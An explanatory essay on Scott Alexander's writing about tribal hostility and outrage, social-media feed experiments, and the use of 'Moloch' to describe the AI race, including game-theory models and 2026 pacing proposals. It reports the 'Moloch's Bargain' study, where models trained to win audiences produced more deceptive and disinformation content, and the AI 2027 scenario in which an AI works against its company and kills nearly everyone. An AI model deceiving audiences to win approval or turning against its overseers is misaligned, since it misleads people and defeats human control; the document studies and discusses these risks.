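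### Alexander's own outgroup

Near the end, Alexander uses his theory to explain why some white liberals write so scathingly about "white people" or "America". He thinks these words are often code for the Red Tribe, which lets the writers attack an enemy while appearing humbly self-critical. He then notices that he has just written some ten thousand words attacking the Blue Tribe, supposedly his own, and enjoyed it.

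By his own reasoning, the Blue Tribe is therefore his outgroup. He decides that he is probably Grey, and that his kindness to Christians and Southerners earns no more merit than the emperor's. Thinking of criticising the Grey Tribe makes him angry, which he takes as a sign of what real self-criticism feels like.

The admission is honest, and it should change how people read the rest. The author chose the anecdotes while enjoying himself at the Blue Tribe's expense, and the one important numerical mistake also went against the Blue Tribe. His bias doesn't refute the argument.

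### The Toxoplasma of Rage

The first essay is about whom people hate. In the second, *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014), Alexander asks why people spend so much time arguing about whom they hate. He starts with PETA, an animal rights group that had offered to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they gave up meat. The offer caused outrage, as PETA's stunts usually do. Vegan Outreach, a charity with similar aims, behaves responsibly, and Alexander says nobody has heard of it. Most people who learn about factory farming dislike it, so campaigners need attention more than agreement. PETA gets attention by making people angry.

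He says PETA's offensive campaigns hurt its own cause, but that depends on numbers he doesn't have. A quiet campaign might reach 1,000 people and win over 100, while an offensive one might reach a million, win over 20,000 and repel 10,000. The offensive campaign would then have a net gain of 10,000 people, compared with 100 for the quiet one. It would do worse only if it repelled nearly as many people as it persuaded, or more.

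Alexander's second reason why doubtful cases spread is that they let people prove their loyalty. Defending a shaky accusation shows commitment, whereas anyone would believe one backed by video evidence. He uses this to explain why feminists publicised a rape allegation at the University of Virginia that was discredited after Rolling Stone reported it. He guesses that the share of false allegations among the most famous cases is about ten times the 2 to 8% that studies sometimes give for all allegations, but he doesn't count any cases.

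His main example is a pair of police killings. In the summer of 2014, a New York officer was filmed choking Eric Garner, and a month later an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot Michael Brown. Witnesses disagreed about the circumstances of Brown's shooting. Among white people with an opinion, 63% sided with Garner and 73% sided with the officer who shot Brown. But the Brown case dominated the news for months, and Garner's got wide coverage only afterwards. Over the same period, the share of white Americans who were confident that their local police treated the races equally rose from 35% to 52%. Alexander attributed the rise to spite towards the protesters. He acknowledged that people may instead have thought their own police looked good compared with Ferguson's, but he doubted it because black respondents' confidence fell.

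These examples are hand-picked, and they have other explanations. Ferguson had riots, which are news whatever anyone thinks of the shooting. Publicity can also create a dispute, because a famous case attracts people looking for flaws in it. Famous cases would therefore seem more doubtful than obscure ones even if doubt did not help them spread.

Alexander also reported that posts about charity on his blog averaged about 2,000 views, while posts he had tagged "things i will regret writing" averaged about 16,000. He believed that the charity posts did more good than everything else he wrote. The eightfold gap is evidence that controversy attracts readers, though it comes from one blog and an old chart, and a few very popular posts could greatly raise an average. Both of the essays on political hostility carry the "regret" tag.

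### A parasite with two hosts

Toxoplasma is a parasite that breeds in cats and infects rats through cat droppings. It alters a rat's behaviour so that a cat is more likely to eat the rat, and the cycle repeats. Alexander thought some ideas spread in a similar way, moving back and forth between enemies who each keep the other going. For example, American bombs radicalise young Afghans, their attacks enrage Americans, and the Americans call for more bombs.

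His other example is Tumblr, a blogging site where the only way to answer a post was to copy it to one's own followers with a comment underneath. Every rebuttal therefore spread the original insult to more people likely to resent it. This is the clearest mechanism in the essay because it follows from the site's design and requires no theory about what people secretly want.

At the end Alexander connects this to Moloch. He jokes that he wishes a secret conspiracy ran the liberal media, because it could pick the most clear-cut case of police brutality and keep it in the headlines. But an editor who runs the less divisive story loses readers to an editor who runs the more divisive one. Activists seem to be trapped if the controversy hurts their cause. The media are a weaker example of this, because controversy brings them money and many publishers might choose it even if they could all agree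 to stop.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Researchers can now test parts of this argument on real feeds. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's ranking, which favours posts that people are likely to react to, with a feed that shows the newest posts first. The ranked feed contained 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents and left readers feeling worse about the other side. Readers also valued its political tweets less than those in the newest-first feed. This is good evidence for the comparison with Moloch, because the ranking gave people more of something they wanted less of.

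In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues directly changed how much political hostility people saw in their feeds. Science published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. For a week, the extension moved hostile posts down in some users' feeds and added them to others'.

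People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than a control group did, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. The extra hostility also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but this had faded by the end of the experiment. The researchers equate the change in warmth with about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility. The effect is still small for a treatment that cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91%, and the margin of error for the 2.1-degree increase runs from almost nothing to 4 degrees.

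Their data on engagement only partly support Alexander. Political posts drew more reactions than other posts, much as they did on his blog. But hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, which is hard to reconcile with his idea that the most enraging version of an argument wins. This doesn't refute him, because a post can be hostile without being controversial. X had also already chosen which posts people saw, and its ranking may have filtered out moderate posts that drew little interest.

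A larger experiment found no measurable effect on hostility. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users to either X's ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the ranked feed made people use X more and moved some of their political opinions to the right, but didn't measurably change their feelings towards the two parties. A study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election had also found that turning the ranking off had no effect on polarisation.

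These results are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues changed the hostile posts and little else, and asked about feelings the day after the treatment ended. Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, and a chronological feed also has plenty of angry posts. Hostile posts probably make people slightly more hostile for a while. None of these researchers tested whether a disputed case spreads further than a clear one that is equally serious, which is the question Alexander cared about most.

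### How readers used the essays

The New Statesman, a British political weekly, ran Alexander's second essay on 8 January 2015 under the title *PETA, Ferguson, jihad, Doctor Who, rape, and kitten pics*. The new version was a little more cautious. It replaced "I propose that" with "What if" in the claim that the Brown case spread because it was controversial, and it said that many, rather than most, people who learn about factory farming are upset by it.

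The first essay found an audience among conservatives. In *Alvy Singer Liberals*, published in The American Conservative, the columnist Rod Dreher praised it as self-analysis by a liberal examining his own tribe. Alexander had used his last section to explain why the essay was not self-analysis, but Dreher left that section out. Alexander had also predicted that people would use the essay against the Blue Tribe. Dreher was not one-sided, however. He said he had heard conservatives dismiss liberals in ignorance too, and that he would believe a liberal who described prejudice in a conservative workplace. He also quoted the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's summary of the scholarship experiment, which gives the correct figure of about 80% for both parties.

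People in Silicon Valley have since taken up "Grey Tribe" as a name for themselves, although Alexander had told readers they could mostly ignore it. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay noted the appeal of belonging to a third tribe, which makes it easy to label the Red and Blue ones. Another linked to *The Beigeness, or How to Kill People with Bad Writing*, an attack on Alexander published on the blog Eruditorum Press.

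An obvious complaint from the left is that disliking Republicans isn't a prejudice like racism, because people choose their politics and some political choices, such as voting to ban gay marriage, hurt others. Iyengar and Westwood also thought that people may blame each other more for party than for race because party is a choice. This justifies some anger, but it doesn't easily justify denying a scholarship to a teenager with better grades because he ran a political club, and Republicans and Democrats both did that.

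Activists can fairly object that nobody chose Michael Brown from a list. People in Ferguson protested because an officer had killed someone in their town. Alexander agrees, and says that activists are neither stupid nor trying to fail. But he also asks how, out of hundreds of police killings a year, they couldn't find a better flagship case, and that question makes sense only if somebody could choose one.

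## How Moloch became a name for the AI race

The arms races in "Meditations on Moloch" are military ones between countries. AI appears near the end, as something that will permanently end competition, whether it saves human values or destroys them. Alexander doesn't describe AI companies cutting back on safety to keep up with each other. He comes closest in his reply to Warg Franklin, where a walled state bans research into strong AI and its neighbours continue it. When people now say that Moloch drives the AI race, they usually mean that each developer would like to be more careful but is afraid of falling behind.

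Stuart Armstrong's early response, *Moloch* (2014), kept to the older meaning. He wrote that the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, might study the idea under a duller name. He doubted that competition has to destroy everything people value. He argued that if a politician can win on appearance alone, substance will disappear, but if voters demand some of each, competition preserves a minimum of both. Better information also helps, he wrote, because customers who hear about a poisonous pesticide stop buying coffee grown with it. Armstrong mentioned AI only as a machine whose goals might go wrong and as digital minds doing the world's work, and he didn't discuss rival developers.

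His distinction still applies to them. If customers refuse to use a model that misbehaves, a company has to make its models somewhat safe to sell them. But customer pressure only addresses faults that customers can see. They can't see a small chance of catastrophe, and most of the people it would hurt aren't customers.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit that planned to give away its AI technology so that no single company would control it. Alexander replied within days in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined that the elites of the 1920s feared one country would monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invented a bomb that anyone could make from car parts and posted the instructions to every household. In his scenario, a bomb built slightly wrong destroys a hemisphere, and both hemispheres are destroyed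 within a week.

OpenAI's founders had told an interviewer that if many people had AIs, together they could stop an occasional Dr. Evil. Alexander was more worried about carelessness than malice. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Suppose Dr. Good is a year ahead but needs two years for testing. Dr. Amoral finishes a year before him. If Dr. Good also publishes his results, Dr. Amoral catches up at once and finishes two years before him. Openness therefore lets the most careless developer determine how soon AI arrives, because anyone can use the published work and skip the testing.

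This argument assumes what Alexander called a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from feeble to superhuman so fast that nobody can test the stages in between. He accepted that sharing makes more sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control.

He applied the reasoning of the 2014 essay to AI developers only in the last part. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was heating up, and he thought it was now so intense that "we need to throw every other value under the bus". He had defined multipolar traps in almost the same words, though he didn't mention Moloch here. He feared that humans would blunder into extinction because cooperation was too hard for them.

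### The email to Elon Musk

The essay soon reached the people it was about. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it. Hassabis warned that open-sourcing AI wouldn't solve the safety problem and might make things worse, and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. The researcher Ilya Sutskever summarised Alexander's argument accurately and replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

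The article they were discussing is no longer in doubt. The compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the link, with the sender's name blacked out. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) prints a later court document with Hassabis's name on it. OpenAI (2024) had already quoted the replies to show that Musk had never expected OpenAI to share everything.

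It's less clear that Alexander changed anyone's mind. In June 2015 Altman already expected an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source. That November he proposed bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Sutskever may have been describing what the founders already thought.

### How the name spread

In August 2016, *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) listed Alexander's essay among the main contributions to that year's debate about openness. Krakovna wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, which had also republished Alexander's essay on its website. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, later helped make the name Moloch familiar to a much larger audience.

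In March 2023 the institute called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A few hours earlier, Tegmark had recorded an interview for Lex Fridman's podcast in which the two repeatedly discussed Moloch. One listener, the blogger behind ARKIMEDZ's *Understanding Moloch*, found the idea hard to follow and, because Wikipedia had mostly biblical material, worked through Alexander's examples instead. Such listeners heard Moloch used to explain the AI race before they encountered Alexander's essay.

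Liv Boeree, a former poker champion, did even more to popularise the name. In May 2023 she and the technology critic Tristan Harris gave a talk, recorded by Summit, that linked the race to build human-level AI with climate change and nuclear proliferation. Civilization Emerging's *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, her long conversation with the activist Daniel Schmachtenberger, has a chapter called "Moloch Driving AI Development". In October 2023 she gave a TED talk about companies sacrificing safety for capability, which readers discussed on the EA Forum under *TED talk on Moloch and AI*. By January 2024 the cardiologist Eric Topol had interviewed her on his podcast about "Moloch Traps, and the A.I. Arms Race" (Topol 2024, *Liv Boeree*). Mogi also used the name in a magazine of ideas, looking for a way out in *AI, Moloch, and the race to the bottom*.

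Alexander returned to the subject in AI 2027, a scenario he co-wrote in 2025. A fictional American company finds signs that its most advanced system is working against it, while a Chinese rival is only a couple of months behind. In one ending the company continues anyway and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone, while in the other the company slows down and humanity survives. Dr. Good faced the same choice in the 2015 essay, but in AI 2027 the careful option can succeed.

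### Models that compete for an audience

AI researchers also know the name. The blogger Goedecke considers the 2014 essay one of the most influential pieces of this century for them. One experiment with Moloch in its title is about AI models competing for an audience, though readers might easily mistake it for evidence about the race between laboratories.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item a model wrote two versions, and another model, playing 20 different people, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience would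 think. They used a third model to check the results for falsehoods and other harms.

Harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The biggest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation went from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts after training by the second method. The audience preferred the trained model's posts to the original model's about 57.5% of the time. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

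The results don't always show a bargain, however. Llama's social media posts became more popular while disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Under the first method, Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading (from 0.91% to 1.43%) but hardly more successful. Two of the three headline findings also combine results that don't belong together. El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the numbers come from different training methods. For elections, they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

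This is decent evidence that training a model to please an audience can make it less truthful. It isn't evidence of a race between laboratories, because during training each model competed only against another of its own drafts, and nobody had to copy a rival's shortcut or go out of business.

### The case for calling the race a trap

The best reason to call the AI race a trap is that the idea explains why people who fear AI are building it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Nine months later Musk wanted OpenAI to pay more for talent because otherwise it would "get whipped by Deepmind", and he said a DeepMind victory would be really bad news.

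Each step is reasonable if the others are going ahead anyway, but together the steps produce more competitors. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that a credible rival made DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it had been before. A laboratory founded to make AI safer can therefore speed up the race its founders feared.

Stopping alone doesn't help much either. A company that stops loses its influence over AI, while its rivals keep going. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty between the United States and China would be fragile too. He reasoned that a few months' lead might decide which country dominated the world, so each would be tempted to break the treaty and would suspect the other of planning to. This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with racing as the equivalent of defecting.

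### Is racing really in the racer's interest?

The researcher Katja Grace rejects the premise that AI companies benefit from racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) agrees that they are racing, but points out that this doesn't prove the premise. Chess champions could compete just as hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, but they would be making a mistake. She compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so a city has little reason to pull in a bigger horse just because another city has one.

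This table shows the difference in numbers. Each row is a different game, and each entry is what one developer gets, depending on its own choice and its rival's.

| | Both careful | Races against a careful rival | Careful against a racing rival | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Always race |
| **Winning alone is worth less** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Do what the rival does |
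| **Racing together is also worse** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Always be careful |

In the second game, the lone racer's payoff has dropped from 4 to 2, perhaps because the AI it rushed to build might turn on it. A developer now does best to be careful if its rival is careful, but still does best to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. With these payoffs, a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. In the third game, the developers don't need to trust each other.

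*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), by a philosophy teacher, makes this argument with a model that includes the risk of catastrophe. Two sides choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nothing changes. If only one builds, it wins as long as it keeps control of its AI, and the other side loses as much as it gains. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides suffer the catastrophe.

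Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10 and catastrophe is worth −90 to each side. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, building alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, which is more than the zero each side gets from a joint pause, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20% risk, building alone is worth 8 − 18 = −10, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The game changes at a risk of 10%, or in general at *W*/(*W* + *D*), where winning is worth *W* and catastrophe is worth −*D*.

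The philosopher was answering Hunter Ash, who had written that agreements can't work unless the risk is well above 50%. Ash argued that countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence is the same as using it, so a side that holds back can't retaliate. In the philosopher's model, Ash's threshold is right only for someone who thinks winning is at least as good as catastrophe is bad. Few people would say they think that, though one commenter said a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might value winning very highly. Several heads of AI companies have said publicly that the risk is real, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk have both put it at 10% or more.

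Ash also stressed how terrible it would be to lose. In the model, a larger penalty for losing never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does require each side to be more confident that the other will pause. At a 20% risk, a side should pause if it is at least 44% sure that the other will when the penalty is 10, and at least 71% sure when the penalty is 50. Aschenbrenner's worry about secret breakouts therefore still largely applies.

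The two sides may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will build regardless of what the second does. The second would then lose 26 by pausing and 18 by building, so it builds too. One developer that thinks the risk is low is enough to keep a more worried one in the race, and the real race has more than two developers.

The third game, in which pausing is always best, is rarer. In the basic model it occurs only if catastrophe is certain, because otherwise a side that expects its rival to build would still build for a chance of winning. The author added in a comment that this changes if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe. Each extra racer then makes everyone less safe, and pausing can be the best choice even against a rival that builds.

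The philosopher's argument shows that people shouldn't assume the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but the race could still be a trap. In a stag hunt, developers who don't trust each other will still race and regret it. But they can get out by proving to each other that they have stopped, which is easier than punishing anyone who doesn't stop.

### Does Moloch let the racers off?

Blaming Moloch may seem to excuse the people who run AI companies. Grace makes a version of this complaint when she says that people use the story of an unavoidable race to justify imposing huge risks on others. She says they also use it to justify giving up on coordination, because everyone assumes that the other players will never stop.

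Some of the evidence supports her. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small model soon, "before Stability or someone else does", in an email that Willison (2026) reproduced from the court documents. Stability was a rival AI company. Altman thought the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding, so he was trying to keep competitors out rather than reluctantly copying one.

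The reply is that explaining what executives do doesn't excuse it. Replacing a reckless chief executive achieves little if the next one faces the same investors and rivals, so it makes sense to look at the incentives. But AI executives have far more choice than the thousand fish farmers in Alexander's lake, because there are few of them, they know each other and governments listen to them. A commenter on Boeree's TED talk suggested looking at how free leaders are to refuse "the Moloch game", what they would lose by refusing and whether they are willing to. By that standard, leaders who say they can't refuse should at least support rules that would make refusing possible.

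### Slowing down together

In 2026 many people in the industry asked for such rules. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for the leading developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

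These proposals follow the reasoning behind the name Moloch, though they depend on neither the name nor Alexander's Gardener. If every company waits 60 days, one that is a month ahead stays a month ahead. If the race is a stag hunt, evaluators inside the laboratories would help, because they could assure each company that its rivals were being careful. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, that assurance isn't enough, and the government would have to rely on its power to block training.

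Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since Altman's 2022 email shows that the leaders of such companies do think about keeping newcomers out. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by applying the rules only to the most powerful models, which newcomers can rarely afford to build. Chinese developers are a harder problem because an American law wouldn't bind them. Even in a stag hunt, American companies have a reason to keep racing as long as they expect Chinese developers to race.
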